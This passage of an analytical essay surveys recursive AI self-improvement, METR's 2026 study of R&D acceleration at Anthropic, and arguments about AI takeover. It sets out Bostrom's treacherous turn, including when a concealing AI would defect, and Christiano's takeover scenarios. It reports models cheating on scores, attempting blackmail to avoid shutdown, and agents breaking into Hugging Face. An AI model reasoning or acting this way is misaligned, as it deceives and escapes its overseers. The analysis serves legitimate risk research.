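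This shows that β is above zero, but not that λ/β is below 1. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of researchers therefore went with nearly five doublings of transistors. On those figures λ/β was close to 5, although the count of researchers leaves out the increasingly expensive factories that also made this progress possible.

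Thorstad's point about measurement is harder to answer. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting, so A can double without intelligence doubling. Language models show the same pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On its figures, ten times as much computing power for training adds about 15 points. How large a step that is depends on what it enables people and machines to do.

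### What a shortage of computing power changes

AI researchers need chips to run experiments on as well as to think with. If the supply of chips is fixed, a growing population of AI researchers has to share them. The simplest way to allow for this is to replace L with a mixture of labor and experimental compute, K:

g = (K^γ × L^(1−γ))^λ × A^(−β)

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1. With K fixed and L rising in proportion to A, growth speeds up only if (1 − γ) × λ is greater than β. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that requires γ to be below one-sixth. If γ is two-thirds, each doubling of the software makes growth 19% slower, and the hundredfold jump in labor speeds research up by a factor of only 2.5 instead of 16.

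Even this formula lets labor make up for missing compute without limit. In a stricter version, progress has a top speed. Tom Davidson works through this version in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a number ρ (rho) for how well labor can replace compute. At zero there is no ceiling, and the more negative it is, the lower the ceiling. If labor and compute have equal weight, an unlimited supply of AI researchers could speed progress up by at most these amounts:

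| ρ | Top speed, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.4 | About 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, had argued that self-improvement on fixed hardware would soon stall. They based this on an estimate for American manufacturing of about −0.4.

### Estimates of the returns to research

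Nobody has measured λ/β directly for research that AI does by itself, so the estimates come from research by people. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* has its best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers record the gain from each change and the number of tests they run. The estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, the central estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single average rate of progress and a count of the people who published papers. For the American economy as a whole, the estimates are only 0.25 to 0.32.

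In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI can do AI research, each improvement could well speed up later ones enough to overcome diminishing returns, so that progress would accelerate without any new chips. They concluded that the months needed to train each new model would slow this process but probably not prevent it.

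The main weakness of their case is that AI companies have acquired chips even faster than staff, so it is hard to tell which of the two produced past progress. The figures in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) correspond to software efficiency growing about 3-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold. If researchers get all the credit, λ/β is about 1.3. If compute gets two-thirds of the credit, the effective return to additional labor is only about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

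Davidson accepts that a shortage of compute is the best objection, but doubts that figures from factories apply, because they describe what happens when a firm hires somewhat more workers, not when its workers become far smarter and faster. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models, and that these still need as much compute relative to the models. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet progress did not slow down. This reply is good but not decisive, because companies were also hiring rapidly, and the extra staff may have hidden the effect of having fewer large experiments.

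Another weakness of the ceilings is that they start from today's mix of people and chips. If a laboratory had today's compute but only one researcher, who thought ten times more slowly than normal, the same formula with ρ = −0.4 would cap progress at about six times that researcher's pace, however many people joined. Real laboratories presumably do much better than that already. Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year.

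Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether compute and employees can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024, so if the two can replace each other, companies should have started using far more compute per employee. They did, which suggests that compute and employees are good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. They then found essentially no substitution, in which case self-improvement could take off only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

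The same 27 yearly observations thus support opposite conclusions, and they are also rough. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in the same year OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs.

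Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much a better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. In their model, progress keeps accelerating on its own only if each extra point on the Epoch index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. If they were right, each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) = 1.09), a little over half of the required 15%, but they probably overestimated. This average covers more than a year, so it could hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is increasing.

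They also expect progress to come in spurts. AI may quickly improve one part of the process, then stall when another part becomes the bottleneck. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, improving it can at most double its speed.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (April 2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, gave a dated scenario for a feedback loop of this kind. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to make its algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026. Its systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027. By that autumn, its AI researchers make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and superintelligence arrives around the end of the year. A Chinese rival steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and stays about two months behind. People inside OpenBrain use that small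 gap as their main argument against slowing down.

Some of the co-authors expected a later date even when they published the scenario. In early 2026 they estimated that progress during 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted. They have also rejected the criticism that their forecasting model assumes an intelligence explosion. A substantial share of its simulations have no such explosion, and in more than a tenth superintelligence arrives after 2100.

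By November 2026, a reader sympathetic to the AI 2027 scenario could argue that AI progress had moved faster than its timeline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that Anthropic was several months ahead of it. The comparison is loose because the scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithmic research, while the new evidence concerned how fast models improved overall.

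### METR's study of Anthropic

That evidence came from METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 staff members.

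Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's version of the Epoch index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company had made about two years of progress at the old rate. METR's overall judgment was that progress on clearly specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup.

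METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that estimate very uncertain. If the estimate is right, the pace without AI would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people remained in charge of the research and mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI working fully autonomously would soon contribute more.

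In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff gave a much higher number, saying that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May it had criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report for relying on a small survey with coarse questions. The two figures need not conflict. With λ = 0.6, twelve times as much labor would make progress 4.4 times as fast if compute were no constraint, but only 1.6 times as fast if compute had two-thirds of the weight.

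The speed-up may have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, about when companies began to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before they answer. AI did much less of the research then, so the pace can nearly double without much self-improvement. METR itself thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

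Whether progress appears to have accelerated also depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, which allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. These abilities are the most useful for AI research, and also among the easiest to train because a computer can check the results. METR acknowledged that its measure might exaggerate real improvement for this reason, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

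Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the cuts made them harder to check, but thought that the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The cuts left some criticism of the company in place. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

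Even a precise figure of 1.9 would not show whether the process sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-sustaining progress with a "reproduction number", like the one for an epidemic, which is above 1 if each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

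### How a lead in months becomes a gap in ability

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much progress happens in six months. Suppose two companies follow the same path, one six months behind the other, and software efficiency triples every year at the ordinary pace, which is one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite. The last column shows the resulting gap in points on the Epoch index, using Cunningham and colleagues' figures and ignoring any growth in compute.

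| Pace of progress | Ordinary progress in six months | Leader's software efficiency, relative to the follower's | Gap on the Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 1.7 times | About 4 points |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 3 times | About 7 points |
| Ten times as fast | 5 years | 243 times | About 36 points |

Customers might not notice a four-point gap, but a 36-point gap is more than twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The follower is six months behind in every row, so the gap can grow even if the follower makes no mistakes. A project could therefore pull far ahead in an industry that looks evenly matched. This is why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", in an essay Whitfill and Wu quote.

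The gap may not last, however. If the leader reaches a bottleneck and drops back to the ordinary pace, the follower continues at ten times that pace until it reaches the same point, closing most of the gap within six months. A fast but temporary burst therefore gives the leader a window about as long as its original lead. What the leader could do in that time, and whether it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, depends on how much power its greater ability would give it.

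Theft can shrink the gap much faster. Suppose progress is ten times the ordinary pace and a rival steals the leader's software, which is a month old by the time the rival has it running. The gap falls from five years of ordinary progress to ten months. But the thief still needs chips. With a fifth of the leader's compute, for both experiments and AI researchers, and λ = 0.6, its research runs at 38% of the leader's speed. Over the next six months the leader makes five years of ordinary progress and the thief 1.9, so the gap grows again to almost four years. A rival with little hardware would have to keep stealing, whereas one with as much hardware as the leader might need to steal only once.

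Imitation works more slowly but is harder to prevent. Employees change jobs, customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay for, and knowing that a method works saves a rival many failed experiments. Hanson was counting on these leaks. Less leaks out when a company keeps its best systems to itself, as Anthropic did with the models behind much of the speed-up METR measured. If progress runs at ten times the ordinary pace, a company that holds each model back for three months leaves its imitators behind by what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress. But the company earns nothing from customers on a model it does not sell, and sales help pay for the chips.

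## How greater intelligence might turn into power over humans, 2014–2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the most influential account of how an AI that is years of ordinary progress ahead of its rivals might turn that lead into power. Its central term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A government or company with an obedient AI could hold such an advantage, but Bostrom worried mainly about an AI that held it for itself. In this account, the AI has both goals that favor gaining resources and the abilities needed to gain them. It hides its intentions while it is weak, reaches a decisive strategic advantage, and becomes the single dominant power.

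### Bostrom's argument, link by link

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about making paperclips. He calls some intermediate aims convergent instrumental goals because they help with almost any final goal. They include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. For example, an AI could make more paperclips if it stayed switched on and had more energy and computers.

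Many goals would give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, because staying on leaves it more outcomes to choose from. Suppose that an AI can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If it values the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be its favorite, so staying on is the better choice for nine goals in ten. With 999 outcomes to choose from, staying on is better for 99.9% of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result for ideal decision-makers.

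However, developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. Most arrangements of a car's parts would not drive, but factories still build cars that do. This link holds only if training gives an AI a lasting goal in the outside world, that goal does not include respect for human control, and taking resources serves the goal better than asking for them.

Bostrom lists six abilities he calls "superpowers": improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI would not need all six at the start. One that is superhuman at improving AI could give itself the others, and one that is superhuman at making money could hire people who have them. This argument holds only if great skill in these areas is possible, it carries over from a data center to the outside world, and people cannot match it even with good tools and large numbers.

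In the next step, an AI conceals its aims by cooperating while it is weak. Bostrom calls the moment when it becomes strong enough to stop cooperating the "treacherous turn". Suppose that cooperating gets an AI a share *c* of what it wants, while a successful seizure of power would get it everything and a failed one nothing. Trying to seize power is the better choice only if the chance of success is greater than *c*. An AI that gets 90% of what it wants by cooperating should keep cooperating until it is more than 90% sure of winning. An AI that gets only 10% might try much earlier and would probably fail, which would warn people.

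Even that AI is better off waiting if its chances are improving, provided it expects to be around later with the same goals. But companies now replace their models every few months, and a model that expects a successor with different goals has a reason to act early or give up. Concealment also requires the AI to understand its situation well enough to know when people are watching, and to keep up the deception across millions of conversations while researchers examine its internal workings.

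A decisive strategic advantage requires a large lead in usable power, not only in test scores, and the lead must last long enough to use. Bostrom considers the closest historical case, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to take over the world. He suggests that an AI might be less restrained than human leaders, who are often unsure whether they would succeed, may gain little from more power once they have some, and depend on officials and soldiers who might refuse.

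The last step is to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An AI could avoid mutinies by filling its government and army with copies of itself, provided that the copies keep the same goals and no other AI or state can hold out against them.

The conclusion is only as probable as all the links holding together. In a report and a March 2022 talk summarizing it, Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain by 2070. Each estimate assumes that the steps above it have happened.

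| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
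| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, an estimate Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. This method can mislead through what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many stages and tend to give each a middling probability, which makes the product low. Six stages at 60% each, for example, come to less than 5%. Carlsmith's argument assumes less than Bostrom's because it allows for many power-seeking systems without a single leader.

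Researchers who took the risk seriously had already begun to doubt the older version. In 2020, Garfinkel wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that many people in the field had grown more sceptical over the previous two or three years. He partly credited a 2018 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which argued against a sudden jump in AI ability. By 2026, Christiano was giving the best-known warning that a takeover might be near.

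### Gorillas and conquistadors

Since no superintelligence exists, both sides have looked for precedents. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines, which he calls the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and gorillas now survive only where people let them. People brought this about because they wanted the forest for other things, not because they hated gorillas.

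The comparison between humans and gorillas is good evidence that strength does not protect a species from a more intelligent one. It is weaker evidence about how intelligence becomes power. A gorilla would beat an unarmed person in a fight, and humans did not endanger gorillas for most of the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Human power came from language, cooperation and tools that improved over many generations. An AI might go through a similar process much faster, and it would start with everything people have written down. But unlike gorillas, people are designing their potential rival, can inspect its internal workings and can decide not to build it.

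Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, proposed closer precedents in his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports thousands of miles from Portugal, which gave the Portuguese control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with moderate advantages in technology and experience can sometimes take over a region with far more people and wealth. An AI might therefore need a smaller lead than Bostrom's scenario suggests.

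Historians attribute much of the Spanish success to other causes. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) ranks disease and divisions among the native peoples above Spanish steel. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac before the final siege. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought in that siege, beside tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and the civil war between two of his sons was just ending when Pizarro arrived.

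Disease cannot explain why the Portuguese succeeded, because tropical illness hurt them more than their opponents. But they took harbors and sea lanes, not the land empires behind them, and Chinese fleets beat them in 1521 and 1522. Kokotajlo's examples are also all expeditions that succeeded, unlike that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

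The Spaniards neither planned nor understood the epidemics, which is a reason to discount the Mexican and Peruvian cases. Cortés also depended on local allies, so his 500 men did not defeat an empire by themselves, but the alliances show how a weak newcomer can acquire an army. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to fight the Aztecs and ended up under Spanish rule anyway. An AI with something to offer might find people who have good reasons to help it and could end up under its control.

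### Defeat without a known method

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the strongest version of the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose what a modern AI ends up pursuing, because they grow it by training rather than design it part by part. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would almost certainly pursue goals that leave no place for people. It would win any conflict, and people would die because it had other uses for the planet. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement by the same institute, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

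Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not, and they do not claim to know how the AI would win. An ice cube in hot water will melt, for example, though nobody can say where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky made the same point with chess in his 2023 TED talk. You can predict that a top engine will beat you, but you can't predict its moves, because you would have to play as well as the engine to do so.

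People can make the chess prediction because they have watched engines win thousands of games under fixed rules with equal forces. No such record exists for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, and humanity would start with much stronger forces. The argument works better as a reply to people who conclude that they are safe because they cannot think of a way to lose, since a superintelligence may use methods they cannot foresee, just as a general in 1825 would not have foreseen drones.

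In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, objected that nothing observable before the catastrophe would count against the book's theory. On their reading, an AI that behaves badly confirms that training goes wrong, while one that behaves well may be too weak to rebel or may be hiding its aims.

This criticism is fair to the theory as a whole but less so to its parts. Researchers can test whether training produces aims that nobody intended, whether models behave differently when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching, and whether more capable models prevail over people more often. Physicists at Los Alamos faced a similar problem before the first nuclear explosion. They could not safely test whether it would ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated the answer from known physics. Nobody has a comparable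 theory of artificial minds, which is a reason to distrust near-certainty in either direction. Yudkowsky complained in his talk that there is no "real engineering plan for us surviving" that he could criticize.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also takes the danger seriously, was less willing to leave the method of takeover unspecified. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel, he agreed that a superintelligence would have better plans than any he could describe. But he argued that if a takeover is likely, it should not be hard to give concrete examples of how it might happen, as one draws samples from a distribution. This standard is more useful because other people can examine each example and say where it would fail.

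### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano gave examples of this kind in Toronto on November 9–11, 2026. He had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and had run AI safety for the US government's testing institute. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that September but spoke for himself. The organizer's page, AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026), lists the second evening as "Staying in control of self-improving AI".

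In a published transcript of his conversation with Wiblin, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today. In that situation, Donald Trump would be as ineffective at stopping them as a private citizen would be at stopping the US military. The definition doesn't require a single dominant AI or any deaths, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards.

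He expects AI to have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, controlling drones and robots, and developing new weapons. These advantages would come from numbers and speed as well as skill. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that another four years of progress like that since 2018 could produce billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. The evidence is strongest for hacking, since current systems already carry out complex attacks.

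Christiano thinks shutting such systems down would be harder than it sounds. A government would first have to persuade people that it was necessary, while the AI could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying that a person on the street could not tell whether AI had caused the problem or whether a government or a technology company was abusing AI. Any company or country that gave up its AI would also be at a disadvantage against those that kept theirs. If thieves had already copied the system, switching off the original would not remove the danger.

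An AI could gain power over humans gradually. 24 Chasa's *Експерт от OpenAI* describes an escalation in which the AI first gains control of one company, then spreads to other organizations and wins people to its side. Christiano sees the beginning of such a process in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He says the agents did not see humans as obstacles and lacked the ambition to take over completely.

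A major point of disagreement is whether a small success would grow like this. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds such growth plausible but suspects that many people do not. He writes that it might stop if the AI got the reward it was after and lost interest, judged the next step too risky, or left traces that people noticed in time. A ruler who fears revenge has a reason to keep conquering, but an AI that has broken into one computer to raise its test score has no obvious use for a second company unless it expects people to take the score away.

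Christiano stresses that any probability here is a subjective opinion. In a 2023 interview with Patel, also called *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. His estimates rose sharply in the autumn of 2026:

- In September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).
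- On November 9 he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and of "something like a coin flip" if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.
- On November 16, in Patel's second *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, with a chance of about one in three that superintelligence arrives within the year if nobody slows down.

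He gave two main reasons for the recent change: the performance of AI on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Both are evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive, but his estimate also depends heavily on what that AI would do and whether people could stop it, and they provide little evidence about either. If takeover requires superintelligence, his 10% chance of takeover and one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year together imply roughly a 30% chance that a superintelligence built within the year would take over in that same year. This is only approximate, because the one-in-three figure is conditional on nobody slowing down. Someone who accepts his timing but finds 3% more plausible than 30% would put the risk of takeover over the year at about 1%.

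### Whether machines would want power

Several critics reject the argument's first step, that a machine would have goals that lead it to seek power. The entrepreneur and computer scientist Jerry Kaplan argues in *AI: Think Again* (2017) that AI is a form of automation with no desires of its own, so people who fear machines rising up are mistaking tools for people. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans want to dominate because they descend from social primates for whom rank meant food and mates. They say that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate, and that a machine that did not evolve this way has no reason to acquire that drive.

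This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence itself produces ambition, but Bostrom's argument does not rest on that claim. A paperclip maker would gather resources because they are useful for making paperclips, without any desire for status, just as a heat-seeking missile follows an aircraft without wanting anything in Kaplan's sense. Russell summarizes the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

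In a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, LeCun replied to Russell that the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Limiting the task does help, because a robot that only has to bring one cup by noon would gain little from power over humans. But customers will pay for AI that runs a business for years, and "keep increasing profits" is an open-ended objective. Whether LeCun is right therefore depends on how careful companies will be, and on whether training gives a system the objective its makers wrote down.

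On that last point, the newer evidence favors LeCun's opponents. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat or deceive people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. The models developed this behavior without evolving to compete for rank or food. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarizes a discussion in which Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, rejected LeCun's optimism for a similar reason. Hinton pointed to models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown, and estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. Still, pursuing a high score on a test is very different from seeking power over the world, and most of what current models do to raise their scores is small and local.

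### How long machines will need people

An AI depends on human industry, whatever its motives. People mine the copper, run the power stations and repair the cooling systems. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts. Large clusters also break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Software restarted most of the work, but people had to replace the faulty hardware.

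An AI that killed or crippled humanity today would therefore destroy itself, though not immediately. Gas-fired plants would stop soon after their pipelines did, but nuclear reactors run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings and solar panels last for decades. This dependence is a strong objection to scenarios of sudden extinction in the near future, because an AI that plans well enough to defeat humanity would also see that it needed people.

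An AI's dependence on people is a weaker objection to takeover in Christiano's sense. The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru relied for generations on the people they had conquered for food and labor, and this did not give the conquered their independence back. Rulers usually depend on their subjects, but the subjects can use that dependence only if enough of them refuse to work at the same time, and the rulers can pay some of them, threaten others and keep the rest from agreeing. In one respect an AI without robots would be in a weaker position than the Spaniards, who carried their own swords. It would need human soldiers or police to enforce its threats, and they would have to stay loyal.

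People can also become dependent on AI. If hospitals, banks and power grids rely on it, cutting off its electricity will hurt people within hours, while a lack of new chips might take years to impair the AI.

How long AI will need human manual labor depends on how quickly the number of robots grows once they are good enough to replace it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 robots that can each do any manual job in AI's supply chain, and that the whole chain requires 30 million. Their number would have to grow 300-fold, or a little over eight doublings.

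| Growth in the number of robots | Time to reach 30 million |
|---|---|
| 9% a year, the growth in the world's industrial robots in 2024 | 66 years |
| Doubling every two years | 16 years |
| Doubling every year | 8 years |
| Doubling every three months | 2 years |

The slow rate applies to an industry in which people design the robots and demand is limited. The fastest rate would require robots to build most of the factories that make more robots. According to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), very fast doubling may eventually be possible, but an earlier stage requires no robots because AI could direct human workers step by step. At that stage, AI would still need people for manual work but not for their expertise, so a strike by engineers would be much less effective.

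Robots cannot yet replace the human labor that AI depends on, partly because human hands rely on touch, which machines have been slow to acquire. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, has half-jokingly described Tactus, a touch-sensing textile from Meta, as the hands a superintelligence would need to take over the world. Clark also reports that Dwarkesh Patel expects robots to eventually do much of the work of producing computing power, because this would bring its price down toward the cost of raw materials and tools. If Patel is right, companies will end AI's dependence on human labor for commercial reasons, so an AI that wanted that independence could get it by waiting.

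## What machines that outperform people have shown, 2016–2026

Machines already beat every living person at a few things, so part of the argument about competition can rest on results instead of forecasts or historical analogies. Board games have the longest record. In March 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, four games to one. People have since played much stronger programs many thousands of times, both on even terms and with large head starts, and researchers have trained other programs to find weaknesses in these stronger ones. By 2026 there was also evidence from mathematics, medicine and paid work.

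### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure strength with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts the score:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

E is a player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, and D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. If the ratings are equal, D is 0 and E is 0.5. For a player rated 400 points below the opponent, E = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, or about 9 points from 100 games. At 800 points below, E = 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1 point from 100 games, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

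Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a 44-game match between Tang, a grandmaster who specializes in very fast chess, and an early version of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Tang won one game and drew six, scoring 4 points out of 44. Engines have improved greatly since then. The best have ratings above 3,600 on computer lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so the gap is only a rough guide to the difference in strength.

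The formula treats strength as a single quantity. If A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, then A is 800 points above C and should beat C more often than it beats B. This works well for ordinary tournament chess, but it failed badly for one of the strongest Go programs.

### When human partners stopped helping

In 1998 Kasparov played the first well-known match in which each player had a chess engine's help, the kind of human-computer team Vinge had suggested. For some years such teams did better than engines alone. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. The same year Arno Nickel, a German correspondence chess grandmaster, played three games over many months against Hydra, then the most powerful chess supercomputer.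 He won two and drew the third.

The advantage of pairing a human with a chess engine had largely disappeared by 2017, when an engine playing alone won a major freestyle event. Nobody can give an exact date, partly because draws make any remaining advantage hard to detect. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, almost all top-level games now end in draws, so a human who notices something the engine has missed will rarely turn it into a win.

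A human partner can change the result only by overruling the engine, which helps only if the person knows when to do it. Older chess engines were weak in recognizable situations, such as locked positions where nothing happens for dozens of moves, so a good player could tell when to distrust them. As developers removed these weaknesses, more of the remaining disagreements between player and engine were human mistakes. Chess engines therefore come close to meeting a strict test of superintelligence, under which adding people no longer improves the result. Genewein and colleagues considered this test and set it aside.

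That point came about twenty years after a machine first defeated a world champion. In between, people who were weaker than the machines could still contribute, so a machine's first victory over the best human does not mark the end of useful human work. Other fields may not follow the same timeline, because few people developed engines and AI now progresses much faster.

### Engines that start with fewer pieces

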